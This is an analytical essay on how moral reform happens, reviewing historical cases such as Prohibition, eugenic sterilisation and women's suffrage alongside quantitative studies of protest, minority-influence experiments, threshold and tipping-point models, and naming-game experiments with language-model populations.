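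The campaign for Prohibition had the features that people admire in abolitionism, including petitions, patient organisation, religious conviction and real victims to defend. Judged by its methods alone, it would have counted as a good movement. Anderson's suggestion that a good movement speaks truth to power does not settle whether it was one, because temperance campaigners opposed a rich industry that corrupted politicians but also imposed the habits of a dominant group on poorer newcomers. Her idea that societies learn from experiments in living fits better. Contestation brought in the ban, and the experience of living under it changed the minds of some supporters, including Sabin, and helped to end it. Calling this learning assumes that repeal was right, which a public-health expert might dispute, since drinking stayed below its pre-Prohibition level for decades.

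Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, was a worse cause, and its supporters campaigned more quietly. They were scientists, doctors and social reformers who lobbied legislatures and won over judges. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. In the Canadian province of Alberta, Nellie McClung and Emily Murphy had experienced exclusion themselves and are famous for helping to win rights for Canadian women, but they backed a sterilisation law that lasted from 1928 to 1972.

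The eugenics campaign involved little mass disruption, so it is better evidence about moral entrepreneurs than about contestation. It also supports Anderson on one point, since a process that gave a real say to the people at risk of sterilisation would have been much less likely to produce a sterilisation law. Many of those sterilised lived in institutions, could not organise and had nobody to speak for them. One was Leilani Muir, whom Alberta sterilised at fourteen after telling her she was having her appendix out. She sued the province and won in 1996.

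Histories that cover only admired victories leave out how much those victories had in common with Prohibition. Around 1920, American reformers pressed for constitutional amendments on alcohol, women's suffrage and child labour, and many people supported more than one. The country later repealed Prohibition but kept women's suffrage. Congress passed the child labour amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. In 1925, someone listing recent moral advances could easily have included both Prohibition and votes for women.

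Waiting to see what lasts helps only a little. Alberta's sterilisation law lasted more than three times as long as Prohibition.

| Case | Who was discontented | Leverage | Conflict | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage, New Zealand, 1893 | Temperance campaigners and other women | Mass petitions, allies in Parliament | Rival petitions, no violence | Equal vote |
| Women's suffrage, Britain, 1918 | An organised minority of women | Money and workers for Labour, fear of renewed militancy (disputed) | Marches, arson, bombs, hunger strikes | Limited vote, equal from 1928 |
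| Women's suffrage, United States, 1920 | An organised minority of women | Broad coalitions where parties competed closely | Parades, referendums, organised women opponents | Vote for women, with racial exclusions until the 1960s |
| Women's suffrage, Switzerland, 1971 | Women's associations, with some male support | Little, since male voters had to agree | Petitions, protests, two referendums | Equal vote, in every canton by 1990 |
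| Animal protection, Britain, from 1822 | Conscience constituents | Seats in Parliament, private prosecutions | Mostly parliamentary argument | Bans on some cruelty, with much larger farms |
| Factory children, Britain, 1833 | Adult workers, humanitarian reformers, some children | Mass campaigning, allies in Parliament | Meetings and marches | Age and hour limits, later strengthened |
| Prohibition, United States, 1920 | Temperance women, Protestant churches, opponents of immigrant drinking | Decisive votes in close elections | Saloon protests, then widespread law-breaking | Repealed in 1933, though drinking stayed lower for decades |
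| Eugenic sterilisation, North America, from 1907 | Doctors, scientists and social reformers | Expert standing, access to lawmakers | Little, as the victims could not organise | Laws lasted decades before repeal |

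## Measured effects of protest and unrest on reform

How much protest contributed to a single reform is hard to tell from that reform's history, because so much else was usually happening at the same time. Britain, for example, had bad harvests, riots, petitions and a change of government within a couple of years of 1830. Social scientists have therefore tried to isolate the effect of protest by comparing many places or campaigns.

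### Separating protest from its causes

If towns with riots elect more reformers than towns without them, the riots may have frightened voters into supporting reform. But hunger may have caused both the riots and the votes, in which case the towns would have voted the same way without the riots. Comparing towns with similar incomes and past election results helps, but researchers can adjust only for recorded factors.

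A natural experiment avoids this problem by using something that makes protest more or less likely but has no other connection with the outcome. Researchers often use rain. A 2013 study by Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the Tea Party's nationwide rallies, with similar places that stayed dry. The dry places had bigger rallies and voted more Republican in 2010. The weather that day could hardly have affected an election eighteen months later except through the rallies, so the rallies probably caused the difference.

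Researchers cannot prove that the rain had no other effect on the vote, but they can look for signs that it did, such as rain on days without protests also predicting the vote. The method is also limited because it compares places with each other. If a televised march changes minds all over the country, rainy and dry counties change together and the effect does not show up in the comparison.

Rain keeps people home from protests but leaves their discontent much as it was. Studies that use rainfall to measure the effects of protest can therefore help to show whether progress requires contestation, but they provide almost no evidence about whether contestation requires discontent. An effect of protest is also not the same thing as moral progress, since the method works equally well for causes that half the country thinks are wrong.

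### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers with no land and no vote rioted across rural England over poor economic conditions, not over Parliament. But the general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and nearly all the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

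After adjusting for earlier elections and local conditions, Aidt and Franck found that each extra riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by reformers. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They describe that increase as about half of the actual rise, but it is closer to two-fifths.

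To rule out hidden local causes, they predicted the number of riots in each constituency from the number of days it would take to walk there from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began. The riots had spread from there along the main roads. This method gave an effect of about 2.5 percentage points per riot, roughly five times the earlier estimate and enough to explain the whole Whig gain. As a check, they looked at the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and found that neither the riots nor the distance from Sevenoaks predicted its result.

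Distance from Sevenoaks is the weak point, because places near Sevenoaks were also near London and in the corn-growing south-east. Aidt and Franck adjusted for both, but when they also added each constituency's latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicted nearby riots well. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimate results from ignoring how much the effect of riots varied. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the reform bill, or that voters acted out of fear of revolution. The smaller estimate does not depend on Sevenoaks, so the riots may still have had some effect, but the case for it is much less secure.

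Aidt and Franck's later work also makes the riots look less important. In March 1831, shortly before the election, the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) examined how each member voted and found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural unrest did not. Because the bill passed by one vote, any of these influences could have been decisive.

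If fear did move the voters of 1831, the labourers they feared gained little from it, because the Act gave the vote to more property owners but not to labourers. Aidt and Franck think that voters wanted to satisfy middle-class dissidents who might otherwise have turned the riots into a revolution. Fear of this kind may also spread between countries. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that a revolution in Europe was associated with 75 per cent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. But a government may also extend the vote because ideas and news from abroad have encouraged its own reformers.

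### Black protest in the 1960s

King defended marches as a way of making people face an issue they would rather ignore, and polls suggest that the marches of 1963 did so. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963. Many people's attention later moved to crime and riots, which about 41 per cent named in August 1967.

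Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests affected white people's votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. For each county, he recorded whether a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. In counties that were about 90 per cent white, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while one in which protesters used violence lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points, depending on the data and the adjustments.

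Wasow looked at the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on 4 April 1968, and used rainfall to separate their effect from that of local conditions. He estimated that the protests lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in November. Rain before the assassination had no clear relation to the November vote, and neither did rain later in April, when there were few protests. Wasow also simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, using a more cautious effect of about two points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about three-quarters of the simulations.

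These results are impressive but probably too precise. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so one wet week provides far fewer independent comparisons than there are counties. The rainfall estimate is also several times larger than Wasow's ordinary estimate for the same protests, 1.6 to 1.8 points. Saiegh objected to a similar gap in the study of the Swing riots. A vote for Humphrey is also only a rough measure of beliefs about racial equality, because people also vote on taxes, wars and the candidate's manner.

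Applying the results to other periods is also risky. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s took place near a peak of racial tension and did far more damage than recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues found a different reaction to the 1992 Los Angeles riot, after which voters there became more favourable to some ballot measures on education. Fear gives people an obvious reason to vote for a candidate who promises law and order, as Nixon did, but less reason to vote against money for schools.

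Nonviolent protest does not reliably advance reform. The Poor People's Campaign of 1968, which Martin Luther King Jr. was planning when he died, had on average no discernible effect on congressional elections that year or in 1970. In the South, its protests were associated with fewer votes for Democrats.

All these studies cover a few years at most. Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, used surveys of more than 150,000 people to look for effects that lasted decades. White people in counties that had civil rights protests in the early 1960s held more liberal views on race and were more likely to be Democrats than white people elsewhere.

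Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites' Racial Attitudes?*, object that Mazumder left out college education, which predicts both protest and racial attitudes. Students organised many of the sit-ins, and a county that had a university in 1960 probably still has one. Its residents may be more liberal today because of the university, whether or not anyone protested there. This objection leaves Mazumder's result as weak evidence that local protests changed local beliefs. But the movement may still have changed minds in every county at once, since white people across the country could watch on television as police in Birmingham attacked demonstrators.

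### Nonviolent and armed campaigns

The best-known claim about tactics comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which compared campaigns around the world to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among the 565 that had ended, the success rates were 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak.

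Chenoweth thinks nonviolent movements do better than violent ones because they attract more people, and more kinds of people. Someone with a job and small children may join a strike but is unlikely to join a guerrilla army. People the regime depends on are also more likely to stop cooperating when a movement is large and varied. Serbian security forces refused to fire on crowds in 2000, for example, and many white business owners in South Africa came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

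But nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. About 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent have since 2010. The success rate for violent campaigns has dropped to 8 per cent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have ended in defeat since 2010. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for nonviolent campaigns, since it covers a narrower set of movements and probably some later years.

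Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, a 2022 paper by Chenoweth and Christopher Shay, finds that incidental violence by protesters has become more common. But Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements have also come to rely too heavily on demonstrations, which are easier to organise than general strikes but also easier for governments to ignore.

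Organisers choose their tactics, so these comparisons are not natural experiments. People who face an especially brutal government may take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless, and violent campaigns would then fail more often because they had stronger opponents. Chenoweth replies that the difference remains after adjusting for regime type, military capacity and repression. The list of campaigns may also be missing peaceful movements that failed early. If the police break up a movement in its first week, historians may never hear of it, and its absence makes nonviolence look more effective than it is. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) repeated the original analysis and simulated the effect of such missing cases.

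The most sweeping criticism comes from Crabtree and Holbein (2026), who reanalysed the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They say that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that other results change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They find no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan stand by their claim, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists their joint working paper from August 2026, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. Until the dispute is settled, it seems safest to say that nonviolent campaigns have won more often, without assuming that they won because they were nonviolent.

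Even if nonviolence had a large advantage, we would learn only a little about moral progress from it, because a movement can bring down a dictator without changing the treatment of women or prisoners. The British campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage would not qualify for the list even if they took place today, because they asked an existing government to change the law.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

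Many movements contain both moderates and radicals, who affect each other's chances of success. Teele suggests that Mrs Pankhurst made politicians more willing to listen to respectable suffragists. Sociologists call this kind of influence a radical-flank effect. The effect can also be negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on reactions to extreme protest. Participants learned about protesters from movements such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, who either behaved moderately or did things like blocking a highway or vandalising property. People who learned about the more extreme actions supported the movement less. In most of the experiments they also became less favourable to its cause, and this was largely true whatever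 their politics. They thought the actions immoral and found it harder to identify with the protesters.

Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that extreme tactics can also help a movement's moderates. In two experiments about animal rights and climate change, participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, even though the description of the moderates stayed the same. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

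The two papers are compatible, because a group that breaks windows can lose some support while a group that doesn't gains support. But the participants were reacting to descriptions on a screen, and gave their opinions soon afterwards. Someone who has missed a hospital appointment because of a blocked road may be less inclined to distinguish between climate groups.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the disruption. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation. This fits the experiments, but the study had no comparison group that had missed the news, and people who were becoming more sympathetic to environmentalism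 anyway may have paid more attention to both organisations.

An armed flank seems less useful than an unarmed, disruptive one. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined nonviolent campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006 and, according to Molly Wallace's summary for PeaceWorker, found that adding violence did not generally help. Moderates may look reasonable next to protesters blocking a motorway, but they may be taken for representatives of a guerrilla army, which also gives the government an excuse to arrest them.

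Manekin and Mitts (2022) reported that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when excluded ethnic minorities lead them. In their experiments, people saw a minority's protest as more violent, and as needing more policing, than an identical protest by the majority. In *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, Dollbaum, Dollbaum and Borbáth (2023) reran the analyses and found effects in the same general direction, though less consistently. The people with the strongest complaint may therefore benefit least from peaceful protest, and may need allies whom the majority finds less threatening.

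### Changing laws and changing beliefs

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. Blocking a road may make a movement less popular but still help it get a law passed if ministers want the disruption to stop. Popularity matters more when the movement needs to win an election or a referendum. The Swiss campaign for women's suffrage could not have succeeded by frightening ministers, because male voters decided the question in a referendum.

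Changing what people believe appears to be harder. Reny and Newman studied the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which were among the largest in American history. Liberals and people with little racial prejudice quickly came to think worse of the police and to see more discrimination against Black people. Conservatives and more prejudiced people changed their views little or only briefly.

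Getting sympathetic people to care about an issue may be enough to change a law, since they can vote on it or write to a legislator. Anderson's account of experiments in living suggests that people's beliefs may then change after they have lived under the new law. But a study would have to follow people for decades to show this, and the only one that tried, Mazumder's, has the problem that it left universities out of its analysis.

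The critical review *Do Protests Work?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 90 per cent probability that protests work in certain contexts, but reports uncertainty about how well the results generalise. The 90 per cent estimate seems about right for effects on votes and laws, but too high for effects on moral beliefs.

Evidence that protest had an effect does not show that reform was impossible without it. A study that uses rainfall to estimate this effect measures what happens when somewhat fewer people protest in some places while others in the country still protest, so it cannot show what would happen if nobody protested anywhere. Aidt and Franck note that the Whig leaders wanted reform before the riots began, and that the election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear. They write that Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself without the riots, "but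 not in 1832".

So the measurements mostly support the weaker version of the claim that progress requires contestation, which is that reform would come later without it. That delay could still matter a great deal. Parliament voted to free the slaves in the West Indies the year after the Reform Act, with the help of voters the Act had enfranchised. If the Act had passed ten years later and delayed emancipation by as long, hundreds of thousands of people would have spent those years as slaves.

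## Experiments and models of how minorities change a majority

In a laboratory, researchers can put dissenters into some groups and not others and compare the results, whereas nobody can remove all protest from a country to see whether reform would still come. Researchers can also model how one person's dissent leads another to join. The drawback of this control is that laboratory disagreements tend to be trivial, such as what colour a slide is or what name to give a stranger's face.

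### Consistent minorities and sincere dissent

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often go along with a unanimous group about the length of a line, even when the group is plainly wrong. But if people always conformed, it would be hard to explain how a majority changes its mind. According to the handbook chapter *Minority Influence*, Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, thought that minorities were at the root of historical change and that they succeeded by being consistent.

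In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) asked groups of six people to name the colour of 36 blue slides. Two people in each group secretly worked for the researchers and called the slides green. When they said "green" every time, 8.42 per cent of the other four people's answers were green, according to study notes on *Moscovici et al. 1969*. When they said it for only 24 of the slides, the figure was 1.25 per cent. Only 32 per cent of participants yielded to the consistent minority, according to another set of notes.

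More people may have changed their minds than admitted it. In a later test with shades between blue and green, participants who had heard the consistent minority shifted the point at which they called a shade green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested for private influence by asking participants about the afterimage that people see on a white screen after staring at a colour. Their participants judged the afterimage differently if they thought the person saying "green" belonged to a minority, especially once that person had left. Other laboratories had trouble repeating this result.

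There is better evidence that people hide the influence minorities have on them. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes a synthesis of 97 experiments in which people agreed with minorities less on direct measures of opinion than on indirect ones. They seem to have wanted to avoid being associated with the minority. An unpopular campaign may therefore have persuaded more people than polls show.

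However, Moscovici's minority was wrong, since the slides were blue, and it still influenced some people. Consistency can therefore help a bad cause, such as Prohibition, as well as a good one.

Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist, was more interested in whether dissent makes people think better. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that they believed came from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for low compensation. In some groups a third person argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, but participants who faced a devil's advocate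 mostly thought of more reasons for their existing view, while a sincere dissenter led them to consider other views.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions that groups proposed. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with a devil's advocate, even one known to hold the view he had been told to defend. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

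A contented society with too few dissenters might appoint some. Nemeth's results suggest that appointed dissenters would help less than sincere ones. But the dissenter in her experiments only had to be sincere, and could have been happy with his own life. The experiments also measured how widely people thought, not whether they reached a morally better answer.

### Thresholds for joining in

A dissenter can seldom change a norm alone, so it matters who joins and when. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter supposed that each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before he does. At that point, he thinks the benefits of acting start to exceed the costs. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will act alone. Most people act only after others have, partly because the police are less likely to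 arrest any one member of a large crowd.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins him, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins him and the riot ends. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds are almost identical.

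The general rule is short. Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and *r(t)* the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*,

and the process stops when *r = F(r)*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already taking part.

In the same example, comfort could prevent protest. Suppose the instigator gets a better flat and now wants one companion before he acts. His threshold rises from 0 to 1, and nobody acts, although the other 99 people are as willing as before. But comfort can also make protest less risky. Granovetter expected teachers with tenure to have lower strike thresholds than teachers without it, since they have less to fear from being among the first to strike. If a guaranteed income then lowered everyone's threshold by 1 in the example, all 100 people would act again.

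| Thresholds of the 100 people | Change | Number who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Original crowd | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | One person needs one more companion | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Comfort makes the original instigator wait for company | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 … 98 | Security then lowers every threshold by 1 | 100 |

Which effect would be larger depends on how comfort changes what people stand to gain, as well as lose, by protesting. A tenured teacher who is delighted with her pay has little reason to strike for more, even if she could do so safely. Her threshold for joining a march about prisons might still fall, because her pay doesn't affect prison conditions.

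These examples are deliberately fragile because they have just one person at each level. A crowd with two instigators could lose one and still riot, and a large country would still have many instigators if only one person in a million were willing to act alone. To have the same effect there, comfort would have to make nearly all of them unwilling to act, or discourage the people who would have joined them next.

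Chance affects small groups more than large ones. Granovetter imagined random crowds of 100 gathering in a city where 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of the crowds would contain no instigator. In roughly half, either nobody or only one person would riot, so a quiet crowd is poor evidence that the city's people are content.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter also modelled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that, nearly everyone does, because enough people have very low thresholds to set off the rest. So if general prosperity made people more alike in their willingness to protest, protest could collapse without the average person becoming any less willing.

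Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. His model shows that a small rise in comfort could stop a movement or start one, but not which is more likely.

### Hidden preferences and sudden change

Thresholds are usually invisible until people act. The economist Timur Kuran, author of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, connected them to preference falsification. He argued that people choose what to say in public by weighing the discomfort of lying against the penalties for honesty, which shrink as more people speak out. A government can therefore look secure while most of its subjects privately dislike it. If a small event then leads a few of them to say so, speaking out becomes safer for others. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many people who took part.

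*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review of mathematical models of norm change, cites Kuran's work as evidence that a committed minority can overturn a norm once it reaches a critical size. His explanation fits the revolutions of 1989 well, but it is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Nobody can count hidden opponents beforehand, and afterwards many people have a reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old government.

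Kuran's theory gives two reasons to be careful about a society that appears satisfied. People may be lying about their satisfaction, in which case change could come suddenly. But Kuran also thought that long silence can change what people privately believe, and he applied this to the Indian caste system, among other examples. If nobody criticises a practice in public, the next generation may never hear the case against it, and then there is no hidden discontent for an event to bring into the open.

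An experiment can set people's private preferences, which historical cases do not reveal. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), participants played a game for money. The better choice for the group gradually changed, but anyone who broke with the others lost money. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them. This happened even when participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. The first people to change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than the others.

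People can keep those traits when they are comfortable, which is mildly reassuring. But participants in the experiment also had a financial reason to want change. The experiment shows how a group can fail to change when most of its members would gain from changing, and it provides little evidence about a group that would not gain.

### The 25 per cent tipping point

Earlier estimates of how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of a population. These came from mathematical models and observations of women in leadership. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the question in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruiting 194 people online and randomly assigning them to ten groups of 20 to 30.

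In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who always used the same alternative name.

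In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25 per cent or more, a majority adopted it. With 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others did so. Two matched groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group that had the extra one.

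The tipping point is below half because people remember only their recent partners. By chance, some people meet several confederates in quick succession and switch to the new name. Everyone who meets them is then a little more likely to switch. Centola and colleagues modelled this by assuming that people choose whatever name would have earned them the most in roughly their last dozen interactions, and the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices. Its predicted tipping point for very large populations is 24.3 per cent. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays well below 50 per cent.

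Ten groups are enough to show that this game has a tipping point but not to locate it exactly, because the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure.

There are stronger reasons not to apply this result to moral norms. Participants had no reason to care whether a face was called Susan or Mary, as long as their partner agreed. A slave owner cared a great deal whether slavery continued, and he would not have been better off giving it up once a quarter of his neighbours had. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can make people resist change. When they added a bias towards the established name to their model, the tipping point rose only slightly, but a slight preference for a familiar name is much weaker than a slave owner's interest in keeping slavery.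 The game also had no committed minority defending the established name, whereas suffragists faced the National Anti-Suffrage League.

Most reforms also do not spread through random meetings in pairs. Almost a quarter of New Zealand's women signed the suffrage petition of 1893, a share close to the 25 per cent figure, but the outcome still depended on two members of the upper house.

The researchers supplied the committed minority, which limits what we can learn about contentment from the experiment. The confederates did not have to be angry, so the experiment shows that a minority, once it exists, does not need discontent to be effective. It cannot show whether 25 per cent of a contented population, or even 1 per cent, would become committed to an unpopular cause.

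### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people in the naming game with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each population usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its last five interactions, but the instructions did not mention a wider population.

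All four tested models formed conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds. Even when individual agents initially picked two letters about equally often, populations usually settled on the same one. The agents reacted slightly differently to histories of success and failure that were identical except that the two letters were swapped, and these differences added up over many interactions.

Overturning a convention therefore took more committed agents when the population had settled on the favoured letter than when it had settled on its rival. Across models, the necessary share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, a majority. With one model, the population abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

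Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the language models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models, when questioned, answered as if they were playing against one opponent. Knowing only to repeat whatever had worked would help different pairs get stuck on different letters. Committed minorities also should not succeed if the models were following a script. This is a good reply to the claim that the models had memorised the result, but it does not make the experiment a model of human society, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat the language models as stand-ins for people.

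Later studies make a single tipping point look even less likely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated large populations in *Indirect tipping* and found one pair of conventions where a committed group of 3 per cent could bring about a change, but reversing it took more than 63 per cent. A minority too small to establish its preferred convention directly could sometimes do so by establishing an intermediate one first, though fewer than a tenth of the two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents required. Human reformers also work in stages, as when Parliament ended the slave trade before slavery. But an intermediate stage can become entrenched, as planters must have hoped apprenticeship would.

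The share needed also depends on how well connected the committed agents are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used choice patterns extracted from four language models to simulate 10,000 agents who interacted only with their neighbours in a network. Where some agents had many more connections than others, the median share needed to overturn a convention was about 3 per cent if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they held the worst-connected ones. British Dissenters may have reasoned similarly when they let well-connected Anglicans speak for the campaign against the slave trade.

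De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to moral disagreement. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others supported and chose a side. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

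*P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]*.

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when everyone holds the other opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The parameter *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning. If *β* is large and *h* is small, a population can keep an opinion that its members would have rejected if they had started evenly split.

In such cases, stubborn agents could shift a population's opinion, and the shift lasted after they left. For example, one model's population kept its new view on gender self-identification. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was stronger, 225 stubborn agents moved a population of 50, but it returned to its original view once they left. A similar lasting shift may be possible when people keep a norm mainly because others do, as Tam says Chinese parents did with foot-binding. But the agents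 had no memory and saw only a list of opinions without reasons, so the experiment leaves out the arguments that most reform campaigns rely on.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulations with language models as "an emerging but still unreliable methodology". Newer models may behave more consistently, but each simulated population would still consist of copies of a single model. This matters because, in Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, small differences between people determined whether one person or a hundred acted.

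## Whether comfort and satisfaction reduce the demand for change

Outside the laboratory, people campaign for a change only if they care about it, and perhaps fewer would care if their lives were comfortable. In the nineteenth century, the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville predicted that people with a little property would avoid any great change. He also thought that revolts tend to come when conditions are improving. These predictions seem to conflict, but later evidence gives some support to both.

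### Tocqueville on property and revolt

Tocqueville argued in *Democracy in America* that almost all great revolutions had aimed either to create inequality or to destroy it. In a country like the United States, he thought, most people owned enough to want order but too little to attract envy. They could not see what they would gain from a revolution and constantly felt they might lose by one. He expected them to keep changing minor laws while leaving the fundamental ones alone.

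Tocqueville's theory is about fear and distraction more than contentment. He insists that none of these small owners is satisfied. Each is busy trying to get richer and has no time for anyone who wants to talk about the rights of mankind. If an AI guaranteed everyone a good income, people would have less reason to fear poverty and more time to listen, so Tocqueville's main argument would no longer apply. But he also feared that a "cowardly love of present enjoyment" would lead people to treat every new theory as a danger, until humanity stopped advancing. A guaranteed income would do nothing to prevent that and might encourage it.

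He thought opinions would be as hard to change as laws. People who live alike come to think alike, and someone who disagrees with all his neighbours starts to doubt himself. A belief may lose most of its followers without anyone noticing, because each gives it up privately and says nothing. Kuran later described much the same process under communism.

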